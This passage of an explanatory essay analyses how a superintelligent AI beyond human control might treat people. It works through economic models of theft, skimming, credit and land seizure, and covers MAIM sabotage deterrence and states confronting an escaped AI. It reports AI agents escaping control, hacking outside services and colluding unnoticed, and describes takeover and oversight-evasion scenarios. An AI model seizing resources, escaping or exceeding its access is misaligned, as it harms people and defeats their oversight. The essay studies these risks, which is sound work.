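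Punishment also costs people something. Suppose the AI could steal zinc worth $10 million. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost $4 million, people will do both, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc instead. If it would cost $15 million, they won't, and the AI will steal the zinc. In this second case, the damage *c* in the inequality *p* × *c* > *b* could be very large, but *p*, the chance that anyone inflicts it, is zero.

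Thompson compares this to how societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. An AI could exploit that tolerance by stealing many times, each time taking too little to be worth a response. The game also assumes that people notice every theft, but OpenAI's agents worked together for months in 2026 before the company found out.

### Moving to a rival

In the second game, people no longer have the power to punish. Several equally strong AIs each control a territory and can rob the people there, but not one another. People can't stop the local AI, but they can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory.

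Thompson takes this idea from the economics of local government. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) observed that a family choosing a suburb weighs what each town offers, such as schools, beaches and police, against its taxes. A town that serves its residents badly loses them to its neighbours. Thompson's AIs compete over how little they steal, in what Thompson calls a "market for theft".

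In each period, the local AI can trade, steal everything or skim, which means taking only part of people's output and leaving enough that they prefer to stay. It never trades, because skimming brings in more. If it steals everything, people leave for good, and it then gets only what it can obtain without them. The AI therefore chooses between one large gain and a smaller gain that recurs each period.

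Let *S* be its gain from taking everything once, *T* its gain per period from taking part, and *s* its gain in each later period after taking everything. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much it values a payoff one period later, relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 100 is worth 90 when it is one period away and 81 when it is two periods away. Taking part forever is then worth

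*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − δ),

and taking everything is worth

*S* + δ*s* + δ²*s* + … = *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ).

The AI takes only part if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

*T* ≥ (1 − δ)*S* + δ*s*,

which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right side is what the AI gives up today by holding back. The left side is how much its income would drop after a seizure, discounted because the drop comes one period later.

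With *S* = 100, *T* = 60 and *s* = 20, the condition is 80δ ≥ 40, so δ must be at least 0.5. If the AI could still earn 50 after people left, the condition would be 50δ ≥ 40, so δ would have to be at least 0.8. An AI that loses less when people leave therefore has to be more patient to hold back.

Even a patient AI only has to treat people slightly better than its rivals would. If a rival would take half of what people produce and they would lose another tenth by moving, the local AI can take almost 60%. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it wants less zinc, is more benevolent or is better at stealing. If all the AIs wanted zinc equally and were equally good at taking it, people would gain little by moving.

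Tiebout's own model needed strong assumptions. It assumes that residents move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on local jobs, and that what one town does has no effect on the others. People fleeing an AI would have few of these advantages. They would have to leave mines, farmland and power stations behind. An AI too strong for any government to punish could probably also close its borders, which the game doesn't let it do. If its factories polluted the whole atmosphere, people would suffer wherever they lived.

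The AIs could also agree to turn away one another's refugees, and exit works only if they don't. Thompson accepts this and treats colluding AIs as a single monopolist, the subject of the third game. The experiments in which models protected a peer don't show whether AIs would make such an agreement.

### A monopolist with a lasting stake

If people can neither punish the AI nor leave, they have no way to act against it. They might still be protected, because if the AI takes everything today, they will have nothing to gain from working and will produce less for it to take tomorrow.

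This argument comes from Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson had read about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but fought off other bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to those bandits. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. A "stationary bandit" who has a monopoly on theft in one area does better by taking a regular share, so that people keep working. He also gains by protecting them and paying for things that make them more productive. If he takes a third of all income, he profits from spending a dollar on a road as long as the road adds more than three dollars to his subjects' income.

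Olson calls this an "encompassing interest" and likens such a ruler to a rancher who waters his cattle, rather than a wolf preying on elk. Thompson's monopolist AI is in the rancher's position. The condition is still δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, but *s* is now low because people have stopped producing a surplus, not because they have left.

This is a bleak kind of safety, because Olson's ruler sets the tax rate that brings in the most revenue, however poor that leaves everyone else, and ranchers eventually send their cattle to slaughter. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would feed, heal and educate them if that raised their output. By the same reasoning, it would have no use for people too old or ill to work.

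The AI might gain by limiting its own power. Rulers have sometimes done this to encourage investment, and Thompson suggests that an AI could promise a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or due process before it took anything. But the promise would work only if people believed it. Olson points out that no court can hold an autocrat to his word, because a ruler bound by a court would not be an autocrat. He found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property. Subjects who expect their ruler to seize their savings invest less, which reduces *T*.

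In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), Cowen objects that Olson's theory treats a dictator as something like a profit-maximiser, and he names Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who don't fit. An AI that wanted only paperclips would fit the theory better than either of them. An AI trained on human writing and thousands of different tasks might have much messier goals, and might pursue some of them even when doing so reduced its income, as ideological dictators have done.

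### Payment in advance

In the last game, the AI expects only one chance to take anything. This could happen if many AIs had a weak hold on the same people, so that others would take whatever one AI left behind. Olson's roving bandits were in this situation, and people under them produced very little. Thompson argues that producing so little can be a bargaining strategy.

The evidence comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), which draws on the reports of about 20 Europeans who travelled in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, went inland from the Angolan coast to get ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns and were usually stronger than the villages, whose residents could not run away. Villagers responded by keeping few goods on hand and asking for payment in advance. A caravan that robbed them got almost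 nothing, but one that gave them cloth, tobacco or alcohol on credit could return months or years later to collect ivory gathered after it paid.

Credit also gave the lender a reason to keep its debtors alive and to deter other caravans from attacking them. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were exporting nearly $4 million worth of legal goods a year through Angola alone.

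In Thompson's version, people first choose whether to produce a surplus of zinc or just enough for themselves. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they don't, the AI can steal the little they have, ignore them and do something else, or pay in advance and wait. Let *E* be its gain from trade, *I* its gain from ignoring people and β its discount factor for the wait. It pays if

β*E* ≥ *I*, or β ≥ *I* / *E*.

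If trade is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 30, β must be at least 0.6. The AI's strength makes it dangerous, but it also makes people's promise to deliver the zinc believable, because the AI can punish them if they don't.

In Leeson's history, credit protected goods that villagers had yet to gather, but it worked poorly when caravans wanted slaves or livestock, because a village could not keep these out of sight until someone paid. Credit agreements rarely appear in records from the first half of the century and became common only as ivory, rubber and wax replaced slaves in the trade. Villages rich in people and animals charged tribute to caravans willing to trade, which helped cover their losses to caravans that robbed them.

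An AI that wanted land, mines or power stations would be more like the slavers than the ivory traders, because these things already exist. The zinc also already exists as ore, so people can withhold only the work of mining and refining it. Withholding work is also harder for a modern city than for a village with its own fields, because a city needs constant deliveries of food and fuel to survive, and an AI could steal those too.

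### When the land is worth more than the people

In the second and third games, Thompson assumes that *S* is greater than *T* and *T* is greater than *s*, so an AI that has taken everything always earns less afterwards than one that takes part. This assumption is reasonable if *s* counts only what the AI can still get from people. But an AI that took everything would also have their land, water, mines and energy, and could put its own machines there. Counting what those machines earned could make *s* much larger.

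Suppose *s* is 70. The condition becomes 30δ ≥ 40, or δ ≥ 1.33, which no discount factor below 1 satisfies. The AI gains 100 at once and then earns 70 in every later period, more than the 60 it would have earned through restraint.

| Yearly income after taking everything (*s*) | Lowest δ at which the AI takes only part (*S* = 100, *T* = 60) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.8 |
| 59 | about 0.98 |
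| 70 | None |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions together: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. In the last row of the table, human work is worth less than the land people live on, and this alone is enough to cause the worst outcome once people can no longer punish the AI. Rival AIs would have no reason to take these people in, a patient monopolist would have no reason to keep them, and an AI that wanted their land would not pay for their labour in advance. Thompson's ranking rules this case out by assumption, so the paper needs a separate argument that human work will stay valuable.

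### Comparative advantage

In a footnote, Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle associated with the economist David Ricardo that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI needs one hour of computing to refine a tonne of zinc, while people need 50 hours of work. If the AI could spend its hour on engineering worth $10,000, it would gain by paying people anything less than $10,000 for the tonne. Thompson expects a superintelligence to have even better uses for its time, such as designing nanomachines, and to leave zinc to people.

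The principle shows that trading with people is better for the AI than leaving them alone, but not that it is better than taking what they live on. Yudkowsky makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, using the example of horses, which were replaced by cars: "It's not always profitable to pay horses enough hay for them to live on." He also notes that Europeans did not always find Native Americans' labour more profitable than their land.

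The zinc example can also include upkeep. Suppose the land, food and power that support the workers for those 50 hours could instead run the AI's computers for two hours. Without the workers, the AI could spend one of those two hours refining the tonne itself and the other doing an extra $10,000 of engineering. The AI would be better off without them even if they supplied the zinc for free.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. If AI can do all human work and can multiply much faster than land and energy supplies, wages may eventually fall below what a person needs to survive. Barnett guessed that the chance of this was about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He stresses that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. That is true under a government that protects them, but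 a dominant AI need not respect anyone's shares or pension. For such an AI, wages below subsistence would be a sign that *s* had overtaken *T*, because the resources that kept a person alive would produce more if used without that person.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion about wages. In this model, human work is worth at most the computing power needed to replace it. Wages stay above zero and are on average higher than before AI could do this work, but workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero as computing grows. The model assumes a competitive market in which workers receive the value of what they add, so it does not cover whether a strong AI would rather take their land.

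The estimates Restrepo cites suggest that people's value to an AI could depend a lot on when it took over. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain performs an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. An AI that killed eight billion people now would destroy most of the world's computing power. In the long run, computers might reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, and ten billion human brains would add almost nothing to that. Counting operations is a crude way to compare minds, since AI systems already do many jobs with far less computing than a brain, but the comparison does give an AI some reason to keep people working at first.

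In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that people could keep good jobs if something limited the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. A dominant AI could ignore legal restrictions, and a shortage of chips would limit it only until it had built more factories.

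How much people produce also depends on their tools. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that if an AI gets more out of every machine than people do, people will be unable to afford machines and will earn only what they can make with their bare hands. Thompson's *T* would then be a share of a very small output.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies three areas in which people still have an edge, including setting AI systems' aims and checking their output, which draws on experience of the physical world. It ranks setting aims as safer from automation than checking, but calls the advantage "strictly provisional". A misaligned AI with goals of its own would not need people to set its aims, so that job would be worth nothing under such an AI.

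Comparative advantage therefore gives an AI a fairly good reason to spare people while chips and robots are scarce, but it is unlikely to protect them permanently.

### An AI that wants nothing from people

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in human output but harms people as a side effect of its activities. Following the economist Ronald Coase, the paper suggests that people could pay the AI to cause less harm, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater.

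The price might be low compared with the AI's wealth. Yudkowsky imagines superintelligences that surround the Sun with solar collectors, and calculates that leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would reduce their energy by about half a billionth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but would have no reason to pay.

A bribe must offer the AI something it wants and can't get more easily elsewhere, and a self-sufficient AI by definition doesn't need what people make. If people did own something it wanted, it could take it. Needing so little energy from the AI would help people most if it cared about them even slightly for their own sake, because it might then consider half a billionth of its energy a small sacrifice. But its restraint would then come from its values, and people would not need to bribe it.

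### How patience could work against people

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But a long life does not guarantee a high discount factor. An AI that could double its factories every year would value 100 units of zinc next year the same as 50 now, because it could turn 50 into 100 in the meantime. Its δ would be 0.5, which is just enough when *s* is 20 and too low when *s* is 50.

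Danger also makes an AI less patient. Suppose an AI has a δ of 0.95 when it is secure. If it has a 20% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival, its effective discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and with *s* at 50 it will now take everything. Olson describes the same change in dictators, who seize property when they expect to fall soon. Rival AIs can therefore harm the people they might otherwise shelter, and they help much more once their borders are settled than while they are still fighting over territory.

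An AI's patience has another drawback for people if the AI can eventually replace them. For example, an AI that seizes everything might earn 20 a year for five years while it builds robots, and 70 a year after that.

| δ | Value of taking part forever | Value of taking everything now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 300 | about 246 |
| 0.95 | 1,200 | about 1,215 |

The more patient AI takes everything, because it cares more about the years when the robots will be working. It could do even better by taking only part while it built the robots and seizing the rest once they were ready. Until then, it would rule people fairly moderately, and nothing in how it treated them would show that this was temporary.

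Some safety researchers have proposed training AIs to care only about the near future, so that they will be less inclined to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson argues that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI that was already powerful would steal more. That follows from the model, but the model starts after the AI has become too strong to punish, and the proposal is meant to keep it from becoming that strong. If the AI could replace people within a few years, a short-sighted one might even be safer to live under.

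### An AI that fears its own sub-agents

An AI might also restrain itself because it could not control the helpers it would need to gain power. Gans (2017) makes this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, using a model where the strong can take everything from the weak at no cost and the weak cannot form coalitions. Gans reissued the paper as a working paper in 2018, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2026.

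Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, imagines an AI whose goal is paperclips and which at first has no power to take things from anyone. He assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in gaining power.

1. If the paperclip AI switches on a power specialist, the specialist becomes stronger than it is.
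2. The specialist wants power and not paperclips, so it takes the paperclip AI's resources.
3. The paperclip AI foresees that it would end up making no paperclips, and leaves the specialist switched off.
4. It can safely switch on research AIs, because they have no power of their own and would refuse to create a power specialist for the same reason.

The AI then has to get everything it needs through voluntary trade, and people are no worse off for its existence. The rival that restrains it doesn't exist yet, and the AI would have to create that rival itself.

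The paperclip AI might try to build a specialist that handed over whatever it seized. Gans thinks this could fail because the specialist could never be sure it had gathered enough power, and might keep gathering more with resources the paperclip AI wanted. He concedes that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself and still keep its original goals. Thompson assumes a superintelligence could control its sub-agents, and so does not rely on Gans's argument.

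Developments since 2017 have made Gans's starting point less likely. Companies now run many copies of one model together, and the copies may share its goals, so an AI might not need to trust another AI with different goals. An AI may also have dangerous skills from the start, as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did. His argument is stronger when an AI considers building a successor much more capable than itself, since it would face the problem its own developers had failed to solve. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 only after a long study of its own mind, and it is safe from its successor because that study succeeds.

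## States that threaten to sabotage a bid for superintelligence

An AI that refused to build a stronger successor for fear of losing control of it would be more cautious than the companies now trying to build superintelligence. If those companies succeed, other countries will have to live with the result, and some have the means to interfere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that these countries will interfere. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

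"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, and argues that the fear of sabotage could keep each power from trying. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The threat of sabotage would put pressure on governments and companies while they can still decide not to build a dominant AI.

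### Why a rival would object either way

Suppose China learns that an American project could produce a superintelligence within a year. If the engineers keep control of it, the United States might gain new weapons, much better cyberattacks and a missile defence strong enough to make China's nuclear forces useless. China could not rely on American promises to hold back. If the engineers lose control, the AI would endanger both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a rival's survival is at risk in either case, so China has a reason to stop the project even if it doesn't know which will happen.

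A state that objected to the whole project would not have to judge whether the AI was misaligned from the kind of evidence that divided the experts over Agent-4. That is an advantage over any check that depends on catching a misaligned AI.

Hendrycks and his colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. People would also be most likely to lose control during the recursion, because they would be supervising very little of the work.

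Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. When they wrote in 2025, China was only about six months behind and progress was fairly steady. China could probably steal an American model, and it could protect enough of its nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack. A commenter defending mutual sabotage replied that six months might become a huge gap in ability during recursive self-improvement, and that stealing a model is itself a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap.

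These objections apply only if the United States keeps control. A misaligned superintelligence could threaten China even if the American government gained no advantage. But governments may take that danger less seriously than a foreign army. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

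### From spying to air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions.

1. **Espionage.** Spies and hackers find out what the project is doing.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders tamper with the model or its training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Attackers disable a data centre's cooling or power supply and no longer hide that someone is responsible.
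4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles, drones or saboteurs destroy the data centres.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds grimmer possibilities, including assassinating leading researchers and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the country, which would wreck electronics over a wide area. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating an attack. They predict that states will behave this way and recommend making the standoff safer.

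The threat is plausible because AI still depends heavily on chips and energy. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the standoff stable by explaining in advance which projects they would sabotage and how far they would go. States would also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals panic. They would need to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. Spies could make some of these distinctions at first, and inspectors, perhaps with help from AI, could do more later.

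*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds this plan circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, because intelligence agencies already spy on their rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them. They also doubt that governments would accept inspections without some pressure.

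### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls MAD, or mutual assured destruction. Under MAD, neither side launches a nuclear attack because enough of its enemy's weapons would survive to destroy it in return. MAIM relies on sabotage rather than revenge. The sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, so it can work even if nobody finds out who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore object when critics judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

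Prevention and retaliation have different requirements, but anyone who threatens either has to notice the forbidden act, say what it is, and be able and willing to respond.

| Question | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Can others see it? | Yes, in time to respond | They can see large data centres, but not easily what the models can do |
| Is the line clear? | Yes, a launch | AI takes over research gradually |
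| Would the response work? | Surviving weapons would devastate the attacker | Sabotage might only cause a delay |
| Would the response risk war? | The war has already begun | Sabotage could start one |

### What outsiders can see

States can count missiles and detect a launch, but an AI's abilities are harder to observe. The Modern War Institute at West Point calls this problem "threshold observability" and lists it among the limits of the nuclear comparison. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too much on chips, data centres and total computing power, when better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

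A state monitoring a rival may see it stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or it may miss a breakthrough that needed few chips. Secrecy and deception make both mistakes more likely, as does the number of laboratories, some of which spread their work over several sites.

Evidence from late 2026 supports Arnold's doubts about computing power as a guide. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the level above which an American export framework had proposed special requirements. A rival watching for models above that threshold would have missed most of the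 year's Claude models if it knew the true figures, and might have raised false alarms if it relied on the public estimates.

Even an accurate total of the computing used to train a model can mislead a state about the model's ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, points out that training a model to reason can add far more ability per operation than pretraining. In its example, the reasoning training for a version of OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-4o. A state that added the two together would see only a small increase from the training that mattered most.

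Released models are not a reliable guide either. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that both companies have internal models far stronger than their public ones. A foreign government that tested only the public models would underestimate both companies. But more than two dozen people talked to Axios, so a competent intelligence service could presumably have learned as much. It could still know that a stronger model exists without knowing whether the model could run a recursion, and even OpenAI took months to notice what its own agents were doing.

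The United States and China probably can't see each other's AI projects equally well. Arnold thinks China can spy more easily, because American companies have been careless about security, while Chinese laboratories have close ties to a government that watches for spies. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so outsiders can learn a lot about those models but nothing about the ones the companies keep back. If China can see American projects clearly and the United States has to guess about Chinese ones, the Americans are more likely to attack by mistake.

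### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at a fleet of thousands of AIs that carry out AI research with no human involvement. Wildeford and Delaney object that a country could approach this line by "salami slicing", taking steps that are each too small to justify a response. A company might let AI do half of its research, then 60%, then 80%, and keep a few people involved so that the work was never fully automatic.

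Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a process may have begun, because AI engineering now relies so much on coding agents. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research shows that waiting is now the exception. No foreign government has treated any of this as grounds for an attack.

MIRI adds that a line so close to superintelligence leaves little time to react. Some researchers think a recursion could succeed within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Factories and data centres are easier to monitor than research, but a ban on them would also stop much harmless and useful AI.

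Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney points out that nobody has said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot.

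Vagueness works in these cases partly because countries do not routinely black out each other's power grids, so they can easily stay far from the line. Competing AI companies, by contrast, constantly train stronger models for ordinary commercial reasons. A government might cross a vague line without realising it, or decide that staying well clear would mean giving up too much. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to narrow the uncertainty, and say that mild sabotage could serve as a warning. Such a warning would help only if the victim noticed the sabotage, worked out why it had happened and had time to change course.

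### How much time sabotage buys

The threat of sabotage may not stop a determined government. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) from the research organisation RAND, argues that a state may as well try, because it would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection.

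Some made-up numbers show when this is right. Suppose global dominance is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 20, and rivals have a 70% chance of destroying it. The state can expect

0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10,

so it goes ahead. If the chance of destruction rises to 90%, it can expect

0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10,

and it never starts. But if it has already spent the 20, stopping won't bring the money back. Even a 10% chance of success is then worth 10, and it continues. The threat of sabotage alone therefore works best on states that have not yet built their data centres.

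MIRI calls this deterrence by denial, because the threat makes the forbidden action more likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment adds some further harm. If the rivals in the example have a 70% chance of succeeding and would also do damage worth 50 elsewhere, the state can expect

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5

from continuing, and it stops even after paying for the project. This is the inequality *p* × *c* > *b*, with an expected punishment of 35 and an expected gain of 30. MIRI suspects that MAIM would need punishment of this kind to work, which would make it much more dangerous.

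The damage sabotage would do is also uncertain. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI chips are spread over many sites and operators, and staff can turn off the power to stop an attack from spreading. In tabletop exercises that the MIRI essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace.

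Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can help even if it doesn't stop a project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. It may choose less risky methods if rivals make clear that they would respond most harshly to a recursion. If it ignores every warning and continues, its intentions become obvious, which makes stronger action easier to justify.

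The benefit of a delay depends on the danger one fears. If sabotage set only the United States back by six months, it would erase a six-month lead over China and ease China's fear of being dominated. If each side slowed the other equally, the lead would remain, but researchers everywhere would have more time to work on alignment. That time would reduce the danger of a misaligned AI only if someone used it well. A state that had just lost a data centre might instead cut corners on safety to catch up.

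### Whether sabotage would start a war

Unlike Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes either a very different target. Wildeford and Delaney point to America's 2018 nuclear policy, which said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of warning as proof that vague threats work. But if such warnings work, they also protect American data centres, because Chinese leaders would have to wonder whether disabling one might start a nuclear war.

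Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's commentary raised this danger early, warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Michael Mazarr developed the point in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because MAD kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a constant readiness to do so.

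Arnold describes how such a balance could fail. Each government knows that seeming close to superintelligence will provoke its rival to attack, and suspects that the rival may be closer than it looks. Attacking first may then seem safest.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. A government that believed a rival was about to gain total power might attack even without a written doctrine, and a known series of steps would at least give both sides a chance to back down. They think that trying to dominate the world through superintelligence could count as an act of war. They also expect opinion to change as officials understand the danger, as it did with MAD, which few people would have found sensible in 1930. This is a reasonable defence of discussing the threat in advance, but it does not show that governments could control the fighting once it began.

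Rendall and colleagues also think a preventive war is unlikely in ordinary circumstances. They find it hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. China's dispute over the status of Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would make such a crisis more dangerous.

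The title of their paper refers to three risks of a race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI. MAIM is meant to reduce the risks of losing the race and losing control by threatening something close to war. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how likely each disaster is. Someone who thinks a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly be misaligned might accept some risk of war to slow it down, while someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy would not.

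Delaney tries to estimate whether the threat would work at all, using three steps. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects a superintelligent United States to leave it nearly powerless | About 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

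Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, and the last two are hard to separate because China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. But the calculation shows how a threat can be fairly plausible at every step and still fail most of the time.

### Protecting data centres instead

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep watching each other, and avoid falling far behind. They would also spread out and fortify their data centres and prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so no single moment would give one country total control. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic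 Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

Mazarr's plans for resilience are probably safer if the main danger is a war between governments that control their AIs. They are less reassuring if one of the AIs is misaligned, because a fortified data centre with its own power supply and several backups would protect that AI from foreign states, and perhaps from its own government too. The plans include alignment and control, but these would have to succeed with much less outside help.

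Keeping data centres vulnerable creates its own risks. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might deliberately stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and stop it without missiles. But hackers could also use those weaknesses to steal a model. A misaligned AI could exploit the standoff too, as the fictional AIs Agent-4 and Deep-2 do when they encourage threats that end in a strike on a data centre.

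Rendall and colleagues put more hope in cooperation. They see little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could provoke one. No country gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research could make an accident less likely without threatening anyone, though it would not stop a government that wanted to dominate the world.

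### Pressure before dominance

American pressure on the Dutch and the British worked even after they had sent in troops, because they could still withdraw them. MAIM would have to work much earlier, while the dominant power was still only a project. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult, and conclude that the only chance to stop it would come before it became superintelligent. A government deciding whether to sabotage a data centre would therefore have to act on a forecast of what the machines inside might become, whereas Eisenhower could see British troops in Egypt in 1956.

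A single state with skilled hackers or long-range missiles could damage an AI project early without waiting for partners, which is an advantage over the alliances that so often failed to stop ancient empires. Russia, which has little hope of winning an AI race, might have more reason to attack than China. But the attacker would face retaliation alone while every other country shared the benefit, so each would be tempted to leave it to someone else. If they all waited too long, the AI might already have escaped its makers, and destroying one data centre might no longer be enough to stop it.

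## States facing an AI that is already beyond its makers' control

A government that failed to sabotage a dangerous AI project in time might have to deal with the resulting AI. The AI could have escaped and copied itself onto computers in many countries, or still be inside a company too far ahead for anyone else to challenge. States would still have police, armies, power grids and goods they could withhold, and nine of them would have nuclear weapons.

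AI systems have already escaped their developers' control on a small scale. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 operated unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four online services, according to an opinion article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems. An AI trying to survive, rather than just cheat on a task, could have used those four days to copy itself to machines its developer didn't know about.

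### Identifying the attacker

RAND, a research organisation, has rehearsed such a crisis with current and former American officials, among others. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, someone had hijacked vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

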